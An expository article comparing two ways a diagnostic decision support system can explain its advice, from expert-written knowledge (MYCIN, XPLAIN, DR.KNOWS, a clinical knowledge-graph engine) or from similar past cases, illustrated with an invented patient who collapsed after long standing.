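# Explaining a diagnostic AI's advice from expert knowledge or from past cases

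## What a diagnostic system can show its user

A diagnostic decision support system is software that recommends a diagnosis to a person who makes the final choice. That person is usually a doctor, although engineers use similar software to find out why a machine has failed. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional medical design, in which the software matches a patient's details against a computerised store of clinical knowledge and passes its assessment to the clinician. Other systems have no such store and learn patterns from the records of earlier patients. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026) describes this split between rules that experts wrote by hand and learning from historical data as the traditional division of the field.

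However a diagnostic system works, it can give a reason along with its answer. The reason can come from medical knowledge that experts wrote down or from past patients who resembled the present one. Either way, the doctor still has to decide whether to take the advice.

### Why the advice needs judging

Sudden blackouts are a good example because doctors often misdiagnose them. Three conditions cause over 90% of them. Syncope, or fainting, is a short loss of consciousness that happens when too little blood reaches the brain. An epileptic seizure comes from abnormal electrical activity in the brain. A psychogenic non-epileptic seizure can look very similar but does not come from such activity. Some doctors prefer to call it a functional or dissociative seizure.

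Wardrope, Ferrar and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Machine-Learning Clinical Decision Aid for the Differential Diagnosis*, report that 20% to 30% of patients with blackouts get the wrong diagnosis or the wrong management. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts patients into categories, to choose between three conditions that cause blackouts using a patient's age and eight symptoms. They tested it on 78 new patients, whose diagnoses two experts settled at least six months later. The classifier correctly diagnosed 63 of them (80.8%). The doctors who first saw these patients correctly diagnosed 70.5%, though with so few patients the difference could be due to chance.

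The overall figure mostly reflects how well the classifier recognised syncope. The percentages that Wardrope and colleagues give imply that it labelled 68 patients as having syncope, and 56 of them did. It recognised only 6 of the 14 epileptic seizures and 1 of the 6 psychogenic ones. Most of the patients had fainted, so a program that always answered "syncope" would have been right about 58 of the 78.

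The doctors and the classifier also made different mistakes. In 16 cases the classifier was right when the doctor had been wrong or had given no diagnosis, and in 8 cases the doctor was right and the classifier was wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have got 71 of the 78 cases right. Wardrope and colleagues tried a cruder rule, using the classifier only when the doctor had no workable diagnosis, which got 66 right.

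Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, worries mainly about over-reliance. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA uses the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, and it expects the problem to get worse when there is little time to think.

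One of these failures is easy to reduce by increasing the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four interfaces that gave people AI advice, which was correct in 75% of trials. With one interface, people agreed with the AI more often than with another, whether the advice was right or wrong. They followed correct advice 77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%, but overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%. Because the AI was usually right, they still made more correct decisions in total. A rise in correct decisions is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has improved anyone's judgement.

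### One invented patient and two explanations

In an invented case, a 24-year-old who has been standing for a long time turns pale and collapses. The patient's limbs jerk briefly, and within a minute the patient is awake and alert. A decision support system evaluates syncope, epileptic seizure and psychogenic non-epileptic seizure as possible diagnoses and returns syncope.

That is a reasonable answer. NICE, which publishes clinical guidelines in the UK, counts prolonged standing as a sign of an ordinary faint and confusion afterwards as a sign of epilepsy. It also lists pallor as a reason to doubt epilepsy, although it means pallor during the episode. It suggests suspecting psychogenic seizures mainly in people whose blackouts persist, for instance if the attacks change over time or last unusually long. The jerking is harder to interpret. NICE warns that brief seizure-like movements often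 happen in simple faints, while prolonged jerking suggests epilepsy. *Pediatric reflex syncope*, a review of fainting in children, reports that more than 20 rhythmic jerks strongly favour epilepsy, and that the jerks in a faint are fewer, shorter and not synchronised with each other. Nobody counted this patient's jerks, so the answer remains somewhat uncertain.

The system could support its answer in either of these ways:

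| Explanation from expert knowledge | Explanation from past cases |
|---|---|
| Long standing → blood pools in the legs → less blood returns to the heart → blood pressure falls → too little blood reaches the brain → syncope | Of the 10 most similar past patients, 7 had syncope, 2 had an epileptic seizure and 1 had a psychogenic non-epileptic seizure |

The causal chain is a knowledge-driven explanation, which cites facts, rules or causal links that experts wrote or approved. The links might come from a knowledge graph, a network of concepts joined by labelled links. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe the usual unit as a triple, which consists of a concept, a relation and another concept. For example, "Long standing – causes – pooling of blood" is a triple, and software can assemble the whole chain by stepping from one triple to the next. A well-kept graph also records each link's provenance,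 or where it came from, such as a particular guideline and its date. Past cases need provenance too, including which hospital a record came from and who made the diagnosis.

The physiology in the chain is sound but incomplete. Laranjo, Oliveira and Rocha (2026) describe the same steps in *From Mechanism to Management in Vasovagal Syncope*, their review of the common faint. They add that the body normally compensates by tightening blood vessels and speeding up the heart, and that people faint when this compensation fails. They also caution against treating the mechanisms as a fixed sequence that occurs in every patient. So the chain explains how standing can lead to a faint, but doesn't show that it did so here. The chain is also more specific than the system's answer. "Syncope" includes faints caused by a dangerous heart rhythm, which is one reason NICE wants an electrocardiogram (a recording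 of the heart's electrical activity), while the chain describes a different and mostly harmless kind.

The count of similar patients is a data-driven explanation, which here means one that cites similar past cases and their outcomes, though the term can cover anything drawn from records. The cases are stored in a case base, a database of past cases with their findings and recorded diagnoses. In *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, Chari (2024) distinguishes case-based explanations, which rest on actual prior cases, from statistical ones, which give numerical evidence about how likely something is. "7 of 10" has elements of both, and a doctor who could open the ten records would learn more than one who saw only the count.

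The nearest neighbour is the past case most similar to the present one, and it depends on how the software measures similarity. The nearest unlike neighbour is the most similar past case that had a different diagnosis. For the invented patient, it might be someone who also collapsed after standing and jerked, but who stayed confused for ten minutes and turned out to have epilepsy. A doctor comparing the two records would see the need to ask carefully about confusion. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) lists a 1995 paper by B. V. Dasarathy that proposed using nearest unlike neighbours to help estimate confidence in a decision.

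More recent researchers use these neighbours to explain what would have changed an answer. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) gives the example of someone refused a loan, who might learn most from hearing that a slightly smaller request would have succeeded. An unlike neighbour only helps in this way if it is close, because a reader can't learn much from a pair of cases that differ in a dozen ways. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) therefore allows at most two differences between the paired cases.

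### Where the answer comes from and where the explanation comes from

A system that displays a causal chain may not have reasoned along that chain. Chari distinguishes the method a system uses, the recommendation it makes and the explanation it gives, which matters because developers can combine them in different ways. The table shows the four combinations for the invented patient.

| | Explanation cites expert knowledge | Explanation cites past cases |
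|---|---|---|
| **System reasons from expert knowledge** | Expert-written rules lead to "syncope", and the doctor sees those rules | Expert-written rules lead to "syncope", and a separate search finds similar patients to display |
| **System reasons from records** | A model trained on past patients answers "syncope", and a knowledge graph supplies the causal chain afterwards | A model trained on past patients, or a direct comparison with them, gives "syncope", and the doctor sees similar patients |

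Diagnostic systems have long used expert knowledge both to reach their advice and to explain it. MYCIN, an early program for treating infections, held its medical knowledge as rules and could answer "why" and "how" questions by showing the rules it had used. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes a recent system of this kind, which applies a fixed procedure to each patient and estimates none of its parameters from past diagnoses. In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) built an explanation engine that turns the results of such a reasoner into rule traces (records of which rules it applied) with the provenance attached.

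Chari's own work includes a learned model whose output is explained with expert knowledge. The model estimated the risk of chronic kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes, and a separate question-answering program pulled relevant passages from clinical guidelines to help doctors interpret the score. The model did not use the guidelines to calculate the score.

When both the answer and the explanation come from records, the system can work in two ways. In nearest-neighbour classification, which *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) examines, the software finds the most similar past cases and gives the new case the diagnosis most of them had. If the invented system worked this way with ten neighbours, the 7, 2 and 1 were the votes. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* starts from a different arrangement, in which a neural network or other learned model makes the prediction and a separate nearest-neighbour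 program, its "twin", finds cases to explain it. The doctor might read the same sentence about ten similar patients under either arrangement, but in the second those patients didn't determine the prediction.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the system's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on AI systems that produce text, stresses that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that mattered.

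If someone attached the causal chain to the classifier that Wardrope and colleagues built, the medicine would be decent, but the chain would misdescribe the classifier, which has no causal links in it. The classifier does use age, and in their study the median age was 64 for patients with syncope and 31 for those with psychogenic seizures. It might well have counted this patient's age of 24 as evidence against a faint, and a doctor reading an explanation about blood pooling in the legs would not learn that.

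### The system's confidence and the doctor's

Some systems state their confidence in an answer, such as 80% for syncope. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Establishing this requires checking its answers for many patients with known diagnoses. If 7 of 10 similar patients had syncope, the current patient doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of it.

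The doctor's confidence, meaning how sure the doctor feels after seeing the answer and anything shown with it, is a separate matter. An explanation can change it without changing anything about the system. The same causal chain could accompany an answer at 55% or one at 95% and read equally well. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out may give people unwarranted confidence because it looks like careful deliberation and so implies a rigorous process. The same could happen with a neat diagram of cause and effect, or with ten patient records that closely resemble the new one. An explanation that lowers the doctor's confidence is useful if the answer is wrong.

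### Four views of what to show

One view is that the system should cite expert knowledge, because a doctor can check a causal link against established medical knowledge. People who prefer past cases reply that a link can be true in general but irrelevant to a particular patient. They want to know what happened to real people with the same findings, including those who turned out to have something else. The answer then depends on which cases are in the database and how the software measures similarity between patients.

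Others would show both, since a mechanism and a track record give the doctor different information. But the doctor then has more to read and may mistake two weak reasons for strong evidence.

The remaining view is that explanations of single answers matter less than tested performance. On this view, the most useful thing to tell a doctor about a blackout classifier is that it was right 56 times out of 68 when its answer was syncope, and that it missed most of the epileptic seizures. The evidence lends this view some support. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies in which people used AI explanations, and still consider the explanations' practical value insufficiently validated (*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*).

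The FDA's guidance doesn't favor either view. US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and one condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA recommends meeting this condition by describing the results of validation studies. It also suggests showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient to guideline criteria or comparing the patient with a reference database. Such a comparison is close to showing similar cases, though not the same thing.

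The disagreement depends on a few questions that evidence could in principle settle. One is whether the explanation reflects what actually produced the answer, and another is whether it shows the doctor how sure to be. A third is whether doctors who read it reject more of the wrong advice or just agree more often. The last is what happens when the expert knowledge is out of date or the recorded diagnoses are mistaken. The most useful experiment would give the same doctors the same patients and vary only whether the explanation came from a knowledge graph or a case base. Nobody seems to have run it. The closest studies compare rules with examples, guideline scores with examples, or written reasons with similar images.

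## The case for explaining from expert-written knowledge

A doctor who asks a specialist for a second opinion usually wants reasons as well as an answer. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) describes a dialogue in which the doctor asks whether the specialist considered some factor, or how much one finding mattered. He concluded that most doctors would reject a program that only collected data and returned a diagnosis. Darlington (2008) cites an early study in which physicians ranked explanation as their top requirement for such programs.

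People who favour expert-written knowledge want a program to give the same kind of reasons a specialist would. A diagnosis rests on claims about how diseases behave, and textbooks and guidelines state most of those claims. A doctor can check a claim there without understanding the software or having access to another hospital's patients. When an explanation sets out its claims step by step, a doctor who disagrees can say which claim is wrong, perhaps because the guideline has changed or because the claim doesn't hold for someone taking this patient's medication. An expert can then correct it for every later patient.

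The method also works without past cases, so it can cover a disease that a hospital has never treated, as long as experts have described it. Swartout adds that programs of this kind are usually narrow, and that an explanation can help users notice when they are using one outside its field.

All this assumes that the displayed links apply to the patient and that experts wrote down the reasons that matter, both of which are hard to ensure.

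### Building a path for the invented patient

The software first has to turn the patient's record into concepts in its knowledge graph, so that "went white" and "looked pale" both become *pallor*. It then looks up the links between each concept and each candidate diagnosis, and marks those that fit as relevant to this patient. Finally, it joins the marked links into a path that ends at a diagnosis, and copies the graph's source for each link.

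For the 24-year-old who collapsed after standing, the raw material might look like this:

| Finding | Expert link | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long standing | Often precedes an ordinary faint | Supports syncope | NICE guideline |
| Pallor before the collapse | Pallor during an episode makes epilepsy less likely | Weak support for syncope, because the timing only partly fits | NICE guideline |
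| Brief jerking | Common in simple faints; prolonged jerking suggests epilepsy | Leaves both open | NICE guideline |
| Alert within a minute | Confusion afterwards suggests epilepsy | Counts against an epileptic seizure | NICE guideline |
| Number of jerks: not recorded | More than 20 rhythmic jerks strongly favour epilepsy | None yet | Review of fainting in children |
| Electrocardiogram: not recorded | A dangerous heart rhythm can cause syncope | None yet | NICE guideline |

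The graph's path to syncope runs mainly through the patient's long period of standing, and the pallor adds some support. The quick recovery makes a seizure, the main alternative, less likely but doesn't exclude it, so a careful graph would store that link as a tendency. Psychogenic seizure gets little attention because the record contains nothing about earlier attacks.

An unknown number of jerks is different from a low number, so if the software filled the blank with a zero, it would turn missing information into evidence against epilepsy. If the explanation lists the count as unknown, the doctor can ask anyone who saw the collapse. If it lists the electrocardiogram as missing, the doctor can order one.

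The source column is useful too. The figure of 20 jerks comes from a review of fainting in children, and this patient is 24. A doctor who notices that may still find the figure helpful, but can decide how much weight to give it.

### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections, gave explanations of this kind in the 1970s. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how. The program started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and looked for if-then rules that could achieve it. When a rule needed a fact, MYCIN either tried other rules to establish the fact or asked the user. It kept a record called the history tree, which listed each goal, the rules it had tried and why any rule had failed.

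A user could answer any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. In one consultation, the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the user typed WHY, it displayed the rule it was trying to apply. It had already established that the organism was rod-shaped, was gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain) and could grow with or without oxygen. If the infection had also begun outside hospital, the rule gave strong evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. MYCIN rated the strength of this evidence with a number called a certainty factor, here 0.8.

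Typing WHY again moved up a level and showed that MYCIN needed the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW moved down a level and showed where an established fact had come from. For the oxygen result, MYCIN named the rule that had produced it. For the stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question.

Users could also use the history tree to find out why MYCIN hadn't reached a conclusion or asked a question. One user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. Only one rule could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and it required a round organism, while this one was a rod. Another user asked why MYCIN had never requested a blood count, and could follow the chain of unused rules that explained it. Such answers suit a doctor who already has a different diagnosis in mind. A doctor who still suspected streptococcus, for example, would know to check whether the laboratory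 had misjudged the organism's shape.

### The reasons missing from the rules

Clancey then tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a program called GUIDON. The explanations were much less useful to students than he had expected. His paper *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but could not explain that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Nobody had put this fact in because MYCIN gave the right advice without it.

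Clancey found similar gaps elsewhere in MYCIN, and wrote that its rules, viewed as a graph, were "links without labels". One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism, because its writer assumed that children aren't alcoholics, but the rule didn't state that assumption. MYCIN tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for asking one question before another. The knowledge base didn't even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

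Adding the reasons raises the problem of where to stop, because any causal step can be broken into smaller ones. Explaining tetracycline, for example, soon involves the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey proposed stopping at ideas the reader already has. For bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, he used a general story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. He wrote a program that linked 40 of MYCIN's diagnostic rules to steps in this story. For a rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

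Some of what he saw challenges the view that a diagnosis should rest on causal links. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing reasoning they had used. Experts diagnosing meningitis worked mostly from loose associations between findings and conclusions, then used causal arguments to check that everything fitted. A causal path may therefore be a good test of a diagnosis even if no expert would have reached it that way.

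In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) claimed less for the justifications he had earlier wanted to add. In the 1970s he had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now saw them as accounts, written afterwards, of why somebody wrote the rule. They help people interpret and improve the rule but don't prove it right. He had also labelled his 1970s printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but came to think it would have been more accurate to label it a representation of what three particular doctors knew.

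### XPLAIN and the saved reasons

Swartout met the same problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. Doctors need reasons for a dose much as they do for a diagnosis. In 1979 he let medical students and junior doctors use the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary cut in the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program's own "why" function was limited. If a user asked why it requested the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium.

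Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares a program whose code leaves out the medical reasons behind it to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. The programmer used those reasons to write the code, but the code worked without them. Swartout's solution was to have another program write the code and record its reasons.

That program, XPLAIN, drew on two sets of knowledge. The domain model held medical facts, such as the fact that low potassium makes parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker more likely to set the beat, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. Too much digitalis has the same effect. The domain principles held general methods, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a condition that adds to one of the drug's dangers. XPLAIN matched this principle against the facts and found two such conditions for digitalis, low potassium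 and high calcium. It then wrote code to check for each, and saved the steps that led from the broad goal of giving digitalis to the finished instructions.

When a user asked why the program needed a potassium level, the software could look up the principle and facts behind that question. It explained the shared danger and said it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the user then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter explanation that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

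The exercise also exposed a medical mistake. The older program had treated myxedema, a thyroid deficiency disease, as making patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema didn't fit the general principle, so Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature. They found that it makes the drug build up in the body by slowing its removal through the kidneys, and that the program should have handled it differently. This example shows that writing down reasons can expose errors, although the people who caught this one were building the system rather than using it to treat patients.

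XPLAIN reproduced major parts of the digitalis adviser but not all of it. It also couldn't clear up confusion about its questions, like that of one person in the 1979 trial who didn't know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but steady.

### DR.KNOWS and the choice of paths

MYCIN and XPLAIN relied on small knowledge bases hand-built for one purpose. The Unified Medical Language System, maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, contains a graph of 4.5 million concepts and 15 million relations. At that size, the difficulty is choosing which relations to use. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, 2025) presents DR.KNOWS, a system that selects relations and passes them to a language model.

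DR.KNOWS begins with a doctor's daily note about a patient. A separate program picks out the medical concepts in the note, and DR.KNOWS fetches their immediate neighbours in the graph. A physician had already reduced the graph's 270 types of relation to the 107 most relevant to diagnosis (such as "causative agent of"). A neural network scores each path by how well it fits the note. The system keeps the best few and can extend them by one more link. It then writes the paths with arrows between the concepts, adds them to the note, and prompts the language model for three diagnoses and its reasoning.

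Experts therefore supplied the links, but a network trained on past notes selects which ones appear. On intensive care notes, about 19% of the concepts that the best version retrieved matched one of the patient's diagnoses, compared with 14% for a simpler program that listed every medical concept it recognised. The simpler program found more of the diagnoses overall (57% against 37%) because it listed so many concepts.

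The paths helped the language model somewhat. Gao used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and showed it five worked examples. Its score for naming the right diagnostic concepts, which penalizes both missed concepts and wrong answers, rose from 21 to 26 out of 100 with the paths. Two medical professionals also judged its reasoning on 92 notes. They agreed that the reasoning was correct for 51 notes when the model had the paths and for 46 when it didn't. They found omissions in 15 outputs with paths and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

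One of the failures shows that a medically sound link can still mislead. The patient's note recorded no known drug allergies, but the system picked up "drug allergy" and followed a link to an allergy to one particular drug, which contradicted the note. In the same case, DR.KNOWS retrieved a path to cirrhosis of the liver, a correct diagnosis, but the language model left it out of its answer. Checking every link would not have caught either problem, because a doctor would also have had to compare the paths with the patient's note and with the model's answer.

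### The CKG engine and its rule traces

Das and colleagues built an explanation engine that uses no language model. It works on the output of CKG (clinical knowledge graph) Reasoner, a program that covers dengue fever, malaria and influenza.

*Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* describes the reasoner, in which each finding has a fixed role for each disease, and that role can differ between diseases. The top role, "pathognomonic", has a weight of 1 and is for findings characteristic enough to confirm the disease. "Nonspecific" has a weight of 0.15 and "exclusionary" has −0.5. Separate ratings cover how important the finding is in practice and how strongly it supports or contradicts the diagnosis.

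The reasoner also measures how closely the patient's finding matches the form expected in the disease. A fever, for instance, may have three components: its onset, its duration and the temperature. If *d* components match to degrees *q*₁ to *q*_d, the reasoner calculates two numbers:

- *c* = (sum of the *q* values) ÷ √(*d* × sum of their squares), which is highest when all the components match equally well
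- *ρ* = √(sum of the squares ÷ *d*), which is highest when they match strongly

The finding's activation is √((*c*² + *ρ*²) ÷ 2). If the onset and duration match perfectly and the temperature doesn't match at all, *c*, *ρ* and the activation are all about 0.82, but this doesn't mean there is an 82% chance of the disease.

The explanation engine uses these results unchanged. For every finding, it separates three questions: whether the patient's record contains a measurement, how completely the graph represents the finding, and how strongly the finding activates the disease. It then applies rules and exports a trace that lists each step's premises, rule name, conclusion, and reason or source. One rule recommends a confirmatory test only if the record has no result for it and it is on a list of tests approved for that disease.

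For one patient whom the engine assessed for dengue, the trace showed full activation for thickened blood and nearly full activation for a mildly low platelet count. The white blood cell finding had zero activation and was recorded as a measurement that didn't fit dengue, like the invented patient's quick recovery. Two confirmatory tests, NS1 and PCR, had no results, like the electrocardiogram nobody has done yet.

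Das and colleagues tested whether these distinctions matter in practice. They used 90 traces, covering three diseases for each of 30 patients, and made a second version in which findings with zero activation or only partial representation counted as missing. The disease scores stayed the same, but the recommendations changed in 20 traces. In ten of them, advice to rest and drink fluids replaced a call for urgent review. This happened because the graph had only partly represented the patient's thickened blood, so the altered version treated it as unmeasured and a warning rule stopped firing. The other ten gained a confirmatory test.

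They also audited the engine's output for 11,289 patients:

| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| Labels for measured and missing findings agree | 1,703,811 of 1,715,928 (99.29%) |
| Source of the knowledge can be located | 1,715,928 of 1,715,928 |
| Scores match between exported sheets | 203,202 of 203,202 |
| Trace for each patient and disease contains a report | 33,867 of 33,867 |
| Complete runs on sampled patients pass every check | 30 of 30 |
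| Validator detects deliberately inserted faults | 450 of 450 |

All 12,117 disagreements over labels came from five repeated conflicts in terminology, where one part of the output marked a finding as observed and another marked it as missing.

These are checks on record-keeping. Das and colleagues state that the evaluation establishes "structural auditability", and that "clinical correctness and utility require separate evaluation". A source counted as located if it was in the files that come with the software, and nobody checked whether it supported the claim. The two clinicians on the team reviewed the recommendations but not the rest of the medical knowledge. The traces are also incomplete, since some steps list at most eight findings and one omits the numerical test it applied.

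Another gap is that no expert wrote a rule for where the reasoner draws the line between patients with and without a disease. The reasoner sorts everyone in the dataset into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method, using four summary numbers for each patient. The boundary can therefore move when the mix of patients changes. A doctor could agree with every medical link in a trace and still have no medical reason for the final label.

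### What a doctor can and cannot check

A path from expert knowledge is most useful to a doctor who knows enough medicine to question it. It can set out a mechanism, which past cases alone don't supply. If the software keeps missing findings separate from negative ones, the path also shows which question or test might change the answer. A doctor who rejects the diagnosis can say where the reasoning went wrong. However, a source beside each link doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is up to date.

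The path doesn't show how often reasoning of this kind has led to the right diagnosis. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* reports results for four groups of patients tested for dengue. The reasoner used the same medical knowledge and procedure for every group, but it classified 99.6% of patients correctly in one and 55.8% in another. The groups' records contained different findings, and the reasoner reports how much of the relevant evidence it had for each patient. This information might make a doctor cautious, but it is not an error rate. Developers could print the accuracy for similar patients beside the path, but they would need past cases with known diagnoses to calculate it.

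## The case for explaining from past cases

A hospital that has past cases with known diagnoses can also show those cases to the doctor. People who favour this approach think a real patient is better evidence than a general statement about a disease. McSherry (2011), a computer scientist who works on systems that reason from past cases, sees their ability to justify an answer by actual experience as an important benefit. They can, for instance, show a similar earlier case.

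For the invented 24-year-old, a matching record would show that somebody stood for a long time, turned pale, collapsed, jerked and recovered quickly, and that the diagnosis was still syncope after months of follow-up. The doctor can then judge how good the match is. Suppose the earlier patient had just started taking blood pressure tablets, which can cause fainting, and this patient takes none. The doctor may decide the comparison is weak, even if nobody wrote a rule about those tablets.

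Cases also spare experts from having to justify the rules they follow, which Clancey found physicians often couldn't do. A case base needs only the findings and the eventual diagnosis. Lamy (2020) adds that clinicians already reason from earlier patients. His talk, *Intelligence artificielle explicable pour le cancer du sein*, describes a case-based display for choosing breast cancer treatment. The 11 clinicians who tried the display thought it very useful for complex patients, for whom guidelines make no clear recommendation. An expert-written path is also hardest to build for these patients.

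Some people don't find past cases convincing. Schoenborn and Althoff (2019), in *Explaining an Argumentation*, discuss an experiment by Binns and colleagues on how fair people find automated decisions. Participants considered case-based explanation the least appropriate of four styles. The explanation mentioned thousands of similar cases but described only one, and participants objected that one person's outcome didn't have to be theirs. They were judging fairness rather than a diagnosis, but a doctor could raise the same objection. Supporters of case-based explanation might reply that they want readers to judge whether a past case applies to the new one. Readers can only do that well if they have enough detail to see how the two people differ.

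### Finding a similar patient

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by starting from the recorded solution to an old one. The program retrieves the past cases most like the new patient's and reuses their diagnosis as a suggestion. Someone then revises the suggestion if it doesn't fit, and the program retains the new case and its final diagnosis for later use.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a system of this kind for clinics with few resources, in which the clinician does the revising. It looks for stored cases with the same symptoms, a similar duration, and the same age group and sex. The clinician can ask the system's AI model for a fresh assessment however good the match is. The system never collects names or dates of birth, so a lost device would not expose anyone's identity. The drawback is that a stored case is closer to a textbook vignette than to a full record, and might not mention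 the blood pressure tablets.

To find the most similar case, a program needs a number for similarity. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, use a weighted average:

similarity = Σ(*w* × *s*) ÷ Σ*w*

Here *s* is how closely two patients match on one finding, from 0 to 1, *w* is the weight of that finding, and Σ means adding up over all the findings. For a yes-or-no finding, *s* is 1 if the patients are the same and 0 if they differ. For a number, *s* is 1 minus the difference between the patients divided by the largest difference allowed. For example, if ages can differ by up to 80 years, patients aged 24 and 44 have an *s* of 1 − 20/80 = 0.75 for age.

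For the invented patient, suppose the developers give quick recovery a weight of 3, pallor and prolonged standing 2 each, and jerks 1. The case base contains two candidates. One fainted without jerking but otherwise matches the patient. The other had an epileptic seizure and matches on everything except the quick recovery.

| Finding | Weight | Past faint | Past seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery | 3 | 3 | 0 |
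| Pallor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long standing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Jerks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Similarity** | | **7/8 = 0.88** | **5/8 = 0.63** |
| **Similarity if jerks have a weight of 5** | | **7/12 = 0.58** | **9/12 = 0.75** |

With the original weights, the nearest neighbour is the patient who fainted. Raising the weight of jerks from 1 to 5 makes the patient with epilepsy the nearest neighbour, although nothing about the three people has changed. A program that copied the nearest neighbour's diagnosis would change its answer from syncope to epileptic seizure.

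The weights therefore reflect a medical judgement about which findings matter. NICE's warning that brief jerking is common in simple faints is a good reason to give jerks a low weight, but a doctor who sees only the retrieved record can't tell whether the developers did so. Giving every finding the same weight, as Cummins and Bridge did in their experiments, is also a judgement. In this example, it would make the two past patients equally similar, at 0.75 each. The doctor can reject a poor match, but sees only the cases the program has selected.

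Expert knowledge can also enter the measure through an ontology, a formal classification written by specialists. Lamy's program compares types of tumour by their positions in an ontology, so two kinds of invasive cancer can count as partly alike. Developers also have to decide how to handle missing information. For example, nobody counted the invented patient's jerks. Cummins and Bridge consider it an open question whether a past case with a recorded value, or one that also lacks it, would be the more convincing comparison.

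Many programs use several neighbours and give closer ones a larger vote. In Cummins and Bridge's drink-driving example, two drinkers from past cases who were over the legal limit each have a similarity of 0.4 to the new drinker, and a third, who was under it, has a similarity of 0.75. The votes are 0.8 for "over" and 0.75 for "under", so "over" wins even though the closest match was under the limit. If the program showed only one of the two drinkers who were over, the reader would not know how close the vote was.

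### Choosing which case to show

The most persuasive past case to show may not be the nearest neighbour, though that is the obvious choice. To convince someone that they are over the drink-drive limit, a person of the same weight who drank less and was still over the limit is a stronger example than one who drank the same amount. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) built on this idea in *Explanation oriented retrieval*. Their method looks for a past case that has the same answer as the new one but is closer to the decision boundary, the dividing line between one answer and another.

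For the invented patient, such a case might be someone who took several minutes to become fully alert but still turned out to have fainted. If a slow recovery was compatible with fainting, a quick one should be even more so. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, give a similar example, in which a program supports discharging a patient with a moderate temperature from hospital by citing one who went home with a much higher temperature.

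Doyle and colleagues choose such cases with a score called explanation utility. It is a weighted average like the similarity formula, but *s* measures how much each feature of the past case strengthens the argument. A case with a different answer scores zero. If the new drinker is over the limit, a past drinker who was also over the limit after slightly less alcohol gets a high score, and one who drank more gets a low score. Cummins and Bridge report that an expert preferred the case chosen this way to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case.

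The method needs an expert to define a separate scoring curve for every feature and every possible answer. The invented patient, with four findings and three possible diagnoses, would need 12 curves. Cummins and Bridge wanted to avoid this work. Their simplest version finds the new case's nearest unlike neighbour, on the far side of the boundary, then picks the case most similar to that neighbour that has the same answer as the new case. Another version also checks that as many of the picked case's features as possible lie between those of the new case and the neighbour.

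Cummins and Bridge tested the idea on records of 127 drinkers from Dublin pubs. Thirty people saw pairs of explanation cases and chose the more convincing one in each pair. The simplest version beat the expert-designed curves 27 to 2, with one person undecided. However, the participants were staff and students in the researchers' own department, and 16 of them had already heard about the idea. Cummins and Bridge also suspect that their curves for this subject were poor.

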